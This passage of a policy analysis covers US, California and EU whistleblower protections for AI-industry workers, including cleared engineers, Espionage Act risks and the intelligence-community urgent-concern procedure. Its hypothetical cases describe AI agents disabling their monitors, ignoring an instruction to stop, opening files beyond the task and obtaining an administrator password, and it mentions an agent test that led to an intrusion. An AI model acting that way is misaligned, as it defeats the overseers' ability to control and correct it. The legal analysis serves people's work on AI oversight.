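The procedure is less favorable to workers. Under the bill, a worker would first have to complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court only if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year time limit, but this applies to the lawsuit. The complaint to the Labor Department would be due within 90 days of the retaliation, because the bill borrows that procedure from an aviation law. Someone who missed that deadline might never reach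 a court, so Congress should at least consider a longer one.

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, but they want it to address more of the pressures that keep AI workers quiet, using tools from other whistleblower laws. The bill would stop contracts from overriding its protections, but it sets no penalty for companies that include such terms anyway, and employees who don't know their rights might obey them. A ban on such terms, like the SEC's in financial law, would deal with this. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, cites the chilling effect of AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements.

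The Legal 500 also notes that the bill offers no financial reward. Rewards could help people who risk losing millions of dollars in shares, but the SEC pays its awards from the penalties it collects, so the same approach would not fund a reward for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

One reasonable objection to the bill is its breadth. It covers any business that pays workers and uses AI, so a hospital or a bank could face claims as well as OpenAI. Managers and employees will often disagree about what counts as an appropriate response to a danger. But the danger must be "substantial and specific", which should exclude vague fears, and courts have decades of experience with that phrase from cases about government employees.

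In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can block it. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a different bill that would have required developers to build in a shutdown switch (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Even if the Senate had passed Grassley's bill, it could not have become law right away, because the House had already gone home until after the November elections (McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026)).

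The bill was still pending on 5 November and, like the other bills, will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. If both attempts fail, the bill's bipartisan support should help its sponsors in the next Congress.

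Saxena reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace California's frontier safety law, SB 53. If Congress replaced that law, employees might lose its whistleblower protections unless the federal law clearly preserved them or included equivalent ones.

### Going to a journalist

None of the American laws described here protects an employee for taking a safety warning to the press. The OpenAI employees who spoke to the Times stayed anonymous because the company had not authorised them to discuss sensitive matters.

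It makes sense to treat journalists differently from officials, because a published description of a security flaw could help someone steal a model, and a company can't recover a secret once it is public. But press coverage got Kokotajlo a result in 2024 when the law offered him little. An employee whose managers and regulators both ignore a warning may have no other way to get anyone to act.

The EU directive offers a compromise close to what the "Right to Warn" letter requested. It protects an employee who goes public after a regulator fails to take appropriate action on their report within a set time, usually three months. The employee can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if reporting to the regulator would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

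The table shows which reports each law protects, assuming that the worker and the subject of the report qualify.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Congress | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, the state Attorney General or a federal authority | Probably, if Congress counts as a "federal authority" | No |
| California's general law, Section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes, any government or law enforcement agency | Yes, for evidence to an inquiry or hearing; otherwise unclear | No |
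| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | Yes, the SEC only | No | No |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | No | Yes, a US official, in confidence | Probably, in confidence | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes, including the AI Office | No specific protection | Yes, in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes | Yes | Yes, any member or committee | No |

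## What may a person with a clearance disclose?

US law protects some disclosures of classified information to authorised recipients. These can include inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and the congressional intelligence committees. The law protects no disclosures to the press or the public, even if the information shows that an AI system is dangerous and every authorised recipient has ignored the warning. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the protections do not cover someone who bypasses the official procedures by giving secrets to the media or a foreign government.

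The rule against disclosure applies only to the classified information a cleared person knows. An engineer who works on both a secret military network and a public chatbot can report a danger in the chatbot under the same laws that protect other employees. Reporting is harder if both systems run on the same model, because the report must draw only on the unclassified work.

### What a cleared person signs

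Everyone with a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, usually the government's Standard Form 312. The signer promises not to give classified information to an unauthorised person, and the promise normally lasts for life. The form states that it does not override the laws on reporting to Congress or an inspector general.

People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement to let the government check their writing before they publish it, a process called prepublication review. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had signed such an agreement, published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book revealed any secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from it because he had broken the agreement. A federal appeals court upheld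 the review system again in 2021.

An engineer who signs this agreement and later wants to write about AI agents misbehaving on an intelligence project must submit the article for review, even after removing every detail that seems secret. Reviewers may delete only classified information, not criticism, but an author who disagrees with them may have to go to court. If the engineer publishes a free blog post without review, the government has no earnings to seize but could still revoke the engineer's clearance. Defence contracts also commonly forbid a company to release even unclassified information about the work without approval.

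### The Espionage Act

Under the Espionage Act of 1917, anyone who wilfully gives information "relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to 10 years in prison for each offence. If the information is not in a document, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. An account of how an AI agent obtained an administrator's password on a secret network would very likely count as national defense information, because an enemy could try the same method.

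The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, so a defendant cannot win by proving that the disclosure did more good than harm. At the 1973 trial of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, the judge did not let him tell the jury why he had done it. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. In 2018 Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, received a sentence of five years and three months for sending a news site one report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. A judge can still consider a leaker's motive when choosing a sentence.

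A person with a clearance who believes that officials classified information improperly can challenge the classification, but must keep the information secret in the meantime.

### How an urgent concern reaches Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take a classified complaint to Congress. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", which means one of these:

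- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operations of a federal intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not just a disagreement about policy
- a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or a deliberate decision to withhold such a fact
- retaliation against someone for reporting an urgent concern

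Congress widened the first category in December 2022 by dropping a requirement that the matter involve classified information. Some online copies of the law, including PolicyRisk's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, still have the old wording, with the change shown only in the notes.

An employee of an NSA contractor can file a complaint with the Defense Department's inspector general or the NSA's inspector general. Anyone who works for an intelligence agency or its contractors can also file with the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who reports to the Director of National Intelligence.

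| Step | Deadline | How it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The employee files a written complaint and confirms an intention to tell Congress | None | Until the employee confirms this, the inspector general's deadline does not start |
| The inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible and sends it to the head of the agency | 14 days | The inspector general finds it not credible, or decides it is not an urgent concern |
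| The head of the agency forwards it to the intelligence committees, with any comments | 7 days | The head argues that the law does not apply, or simply delays |
| If the inspector general rejects or distorts the complaint, the employee can go to the committees directly | None | The employee must first get instructions from the head of the agency on how to do so securely |

Until Congress changed the law in 2024, the inspector general's deadline ran from the date the complaint arrived. An employee in a hurry can now avoid delay by stating in the complaint that they intend to tell Congress.

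The law has a few safeguards. The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. The employee can tell the committees that theyFiled a complaint, and when, without revealing its contents. If the head of an agency has a conflict of interest, the complaint goes to the Director of National Intelligence and, for a defence agency, also to the Secretary of Defense. However, the agency head decides whether there is a conflict. DeVine cites the conflict rule in the laws covering the CIA and other agencies, but not in the law for complaints that go straight to the Director.

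Courts cannot review what an inspector general or an agency head does under this procedure, so an employee cannot ask a judge to enforce a deadline that an official misses.

### Two complaints that stalled

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about a phone call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence. The Director's office asked the Justice Department for advice instead of forwarding the complaint within seven days.

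The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* concluded that the call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, and that the law therefore did not require the Director to send the complaint to Congress. It added that if such a complaint credibly alleged a crime, the right course was to refer it to the Justice Department.

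The committees received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the employee filed it. They got it because the inspector general had told them it existed and the dispute had become public. The House impeached Trump that December, and he dismissed the inspector general the following April.

Congress responded in 2022 by giving inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It also removed the condition that the matter fall under the Director's responsibility. An agency head should no longer be able to block a complaint by getting a different legal opinion. But the matter must still relate to an intelligence activity, so an inspector general could independently reach the same conclusion as the Justice Department.

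In the next major case, an intelligence employee filed a complaint on 21 May 2025 concerning Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The complaint alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

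The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, first decided that the matter would be an urgent concern if true. In June she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee then chose to go directly to the committees, as the law allows, but needed security instructions from Gabbard's office. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least monthly from June.

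Congressional leaders saw the complaint in February 2026, more than eight months after the employee filed it, and had to return their copies after reading them. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, was still waiting for instructions on how to approach the full committees. When he offered to brief lawmakers, the Director's general counsel warned that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

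Gabbard said she had believed the matter was closed and that she acted promptly once she learned in December that she had to provide instructions. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, blamed the delay on the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and changes of leadership. Fox was a former Gabbard aide, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The Republican chairs of both committees defended her, while Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the copy he saw was too heavily redacted for him to judge.

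The complaint may well have been weak, but that does not excuse the delay, because the law lets an employee approach the committees even when an inspector general finds a complaint not credible. Leaving the request unanswered had the same effect as refusing it. The case also exposed a limit to the 2022 reform. Fox wrote that he would probably not have called the same matter urgent, so how an inspector general uses the "sole authority" may depend heavily on who holds the office.

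Under section 306 of a pending bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), an employee would no longer have to wait for the instructions if the Director of National Intelligence or the CIA Director failed to provide them within seven days. But the section would change only the laws on complaints to those two directors' inspectors general, so someone who complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about an NSA project would still have to wait.

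The bill's prospects are uncertain. Last year's intelligence act passed as part of the annual defence bill, the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and its table of contents lists no section on whistleblowers. This year's defence bill was still unsettled on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

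### Would a loss of control be an urgent concern?

That depends more on whose work the AI agent is doing than on what the agent does. Suppose the NSA uses an agent to sort intercepted messages, and the agent disables its monitor and opens files it doesn't need for the task. This fits the definition well because it is a serious deficiency in how an intelligence activity operates. The definition doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so in this respect it is broader than California's SB 53.

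The same conduct by an agent sorting aircraft maintenance records would probably not qualify, since that is not intelligence work. A developer's own test, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, would not qualify either, because it is not a federal activity. An agent that helps the military choose targets is harder to classify, since it relies on intelligence but serves a military operation. It is also unclear whether the NSA's classified tests of commercial models count as intelligence or cybersecurity.

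The wording of the complaint could matter too. An engineer who writes that agents switched off their monitors on three dates and nobody investigated is reporting a deficiency, but one who writes that the agency is adopting agents too quickly is expressing an opinion about policy. A complaint could also qualify under the category on false statements if officials told a committee that they logged everything an agent did when they knew the logs had gaps, even if the agent caused no harm.

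A complaint that falls outside the definition can still go to an inspector general. But the 14-day and seven-day deadlines do not apply, and the inspector general does not have to make sure that Congress sees it.

### Protection depends on the customer

As originally passed, the 1998 act set out only a procedure for reporting urgent concerns. The protections against retaliation come mainly from later laws, although *Making Lawful Disclosures*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says the act lets people report without reprisal. An AI company's employee may have quite different rights depending on which agency is paying for the work.

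| Customer | Law | Who can receive a protected report | What the employee can do about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department or NASA, apart from intelligence agencies | 10 USC 4701 | Members of Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement and responsible company managers | Complain to the inspector general, then sue |
| Most civilian agencies | 41 USC 4712 | The same kinds of recipient | The same |
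| An intelligence agency | 50 USC 3234 | Supervisors, the agency head, the Director of National Intelligence, inspectors general and the intelligence committees | Seek an internal investigation, then an outside review |

The laws for defence and civilian contractors protect employees who report gross mismanagement, violations of law connected with a contract, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An employee can therefore be protected for reporting a dangerous agent even if nobody has broken a law. An employee has three years to complain to the inspector general about retaliation, and can go to federal court if the agency has not provided a remedy within 210 days. The company must then meet the same "clear and convincing evidence" standard as under SB 53.

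Neither law creates a right to reveal classified information. A member of Congress is a protected recipient, but an engineer still may not describe a secret programme to the member over an ordinary telephone line.

Both laws exclude the intelligence agencies, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*. For civilian contracts, a contractor's employee is also unprotected if the report relates to an intelligence agency's activities or if the employee discovered the problem while working for one. The defence law has a similar exception. The NSA is part of the Defense Department but is also an intelligence agency, so its contractors' employees must usually rely on 50 USC 3234.

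That law did not cover contractors' employees until 2018. It forbids retaliation for a lawful report of a violation, mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a danger to the public, but it leaves enforcement to the president and gives employees no right to sue. An employee who has exhausted the agency's process can ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to arrange an outside review, but the reviewers can only recommend a remedy.

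If two engineers from the same company saw the same model fail in the same way, the one who worked on an Army supply system could eventually take a retaliation claim to court, but the one who worked for the NSA could not.

Contacting Congress has also become more awkward for contractors. On 20 November 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires them to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must withhold anything officials consider privileged, and could lose contracts if they do not comply. The National Law Review notes that the order does not change the whistleblower laws or address employees. But if an engineer complains to a committee about an agency and the committee then questions the company, the company must alert that agency, and officials may be able to guess who complained.

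### Retaliation through the clearance

An official can punish a cleared engineer without having them fired, because the government can withdraw the engineer's clearance. The company must then take the engineer off the classified project, and it may have no other job to offer. The law for defence contractors generally forbids retaliation, even at an official's request, unless the official gives a binding order that they have the authority to give.

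Courts rarely interfere with decisions about clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was right. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who will keep secrets is the executive branch's job.

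Lower courts have applied *Egan* to bar many claims of discrimination and retaliation, because judging an agency's motive usually requires judging its reasons for the clearance decision. Courts can still hear some constitutional claims. A contractor's employee can also usually ask for a hearing before a Defense Department administrative judge, but may be unable to work on classified projects while waiting.

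Congress created a limited remedy in 50 USC 3341(j), which forbids officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. An employee who believes this has happened can appeal inside the agency, normally within 90 days, and then ask inspectors general for an outside review. If the agency finds retaliation, it must try to restore the employee's position and can pay up to $300,000 in compensation.

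The agency wins if it shows that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure. This is a much easier standard to meet than "clear and convincing evidence". The law also requires "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat. An agency can often find a reason for its decision in an employee's debts, foreign friends or minor rule-breaking. The law does not let the employee sue over the merits of the decision.

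### What an AI company's engineer could do

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer works on a secret Army network and sees an agent disable its monitors and ignore an instruction to stop. The engineer could use the lawful routes in this order:

1. Tell the company's security officer and the Army official responsible for the network, in person or over a classified system. They are the people most able to stop the agent, and the company has its own duty to report the incident. The law for defence contractors protects reports to managers who can investigate and to officials who oversee the contract.
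2. If they do not act, file a written complaint with the Defense Department's inspector general, who can receive classified complaints securely. The complaint should give dates and say who already knows.
3. If that fails, contact the armed services committees. The engineer should first say only that a complaint exists, then ask for a secure way to provide the details. The law protects the contact, but the details must still go through an authorised channel.

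If the customer were the NSA, the engineer should still start with someone who can stop the agent. In the written complaint, the engineer should then describe the matter as an urgent concern and say that they intend to tell Congress. An engineer who came across files outside their clearance could describe them to an intelligence agency's inspector general. Since 2024, the law has treated this as an authorised disclosure if the engineer follows the security procedures.

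The engineer should not take copies home as evidence, because keeping classified documents without permission can be a crime even if nobody else sees them. A lawyer needs no clearance to explain the procedure, but cannot hear the classified details unless the government has authorised it. The developer's uncleared safety staff, California's emergency office and the European Commission are not authorised to receive those details either, and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change this.

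None of this guarantees that anyone will stop the agent. An inspector general can investigate and recommend, and a committee can ask questions or threaten the project's funding, but the Army decides whether to turn the agent off.

The choice of inspector general could also determine who sees the complaint. A complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community goes to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who also runs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. He could have to forward evidence that an intelligence agency had lost control of an AI agent while he was responsible for the administration's assessment of AI's risks. Nothing suggests that he has mishandled such a complaint, and his position might help him get a dangerous system shut down. But an engineer worried about a conflict of interest could file with the Defense Department's inspector general if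 the project belonged to the NSA. That department also has a tie to the Force, since Lau and colleagues list one of its undersecretaries, Emil Michael, as a vice chair.

### The case for secrecy, and the case against

The government has good reasons not to let each employee decide what to publish. An engineer may not know which details an enemy already has, and a frightened employee can be wrong about the danger. Official channels let someone with access to the rest of the evidence check an employee's claim before it causes harm.

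Critics reply that these channels work worst when the agency's leaders are the problem. The people who received the 2019 complaint had to decide whether to forward allegations about the president who had appointed them. In 2025, the employee needed instructions from the office of the official they had accused. Senator Ron Wyden argues in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that some whistleblowers fear retaliation if the directors see the details of their complaints. The pending bill would let an employee stop waiting for a director's instructions, but the director would still receive the complaint first. Wyden's amendment for stronger protections failed nine to eight, with every Republican against it, so the next Democratic majority could revive it.

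Using the official channels first may not protect someone either. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance programme. He later spoke to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the following year and he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence, but by then he had lost his career.

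The government's argument is strongest against telling the public. It is a weaker reason to let an agency's head control access to the intelligence committees, whose members and cleared staff handle secrets every day. The executive branch also objects to direct access on constitutional grounds. When the Justice Department opposed a Senate bill in 1998, it argued that the president must be able to control who receives national security information, even in Congress. Congress has never fully accepted this, and the current procedure is a compromise between the two positions.

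DeVine points out that employees who distrust the official channels may be more likely to stay silent or to disclose secrets improperly. An engineer who thinks an AI agent is about to cause deaths may decide that calling a reporter is worth the risk of prison. A secure route to Congress that did not run through the agency would give them less reason to go to the press.

Canada gives some intelligence staff a public-interest defence for disclosures made to reveal a crime, if they have already tried the official channels or had to speak out to prevent death or serious injury. A similar American law would help only in some AI cases, because an engineer who exposed a dangerous but lawful use of an AI agent could still go to prison.
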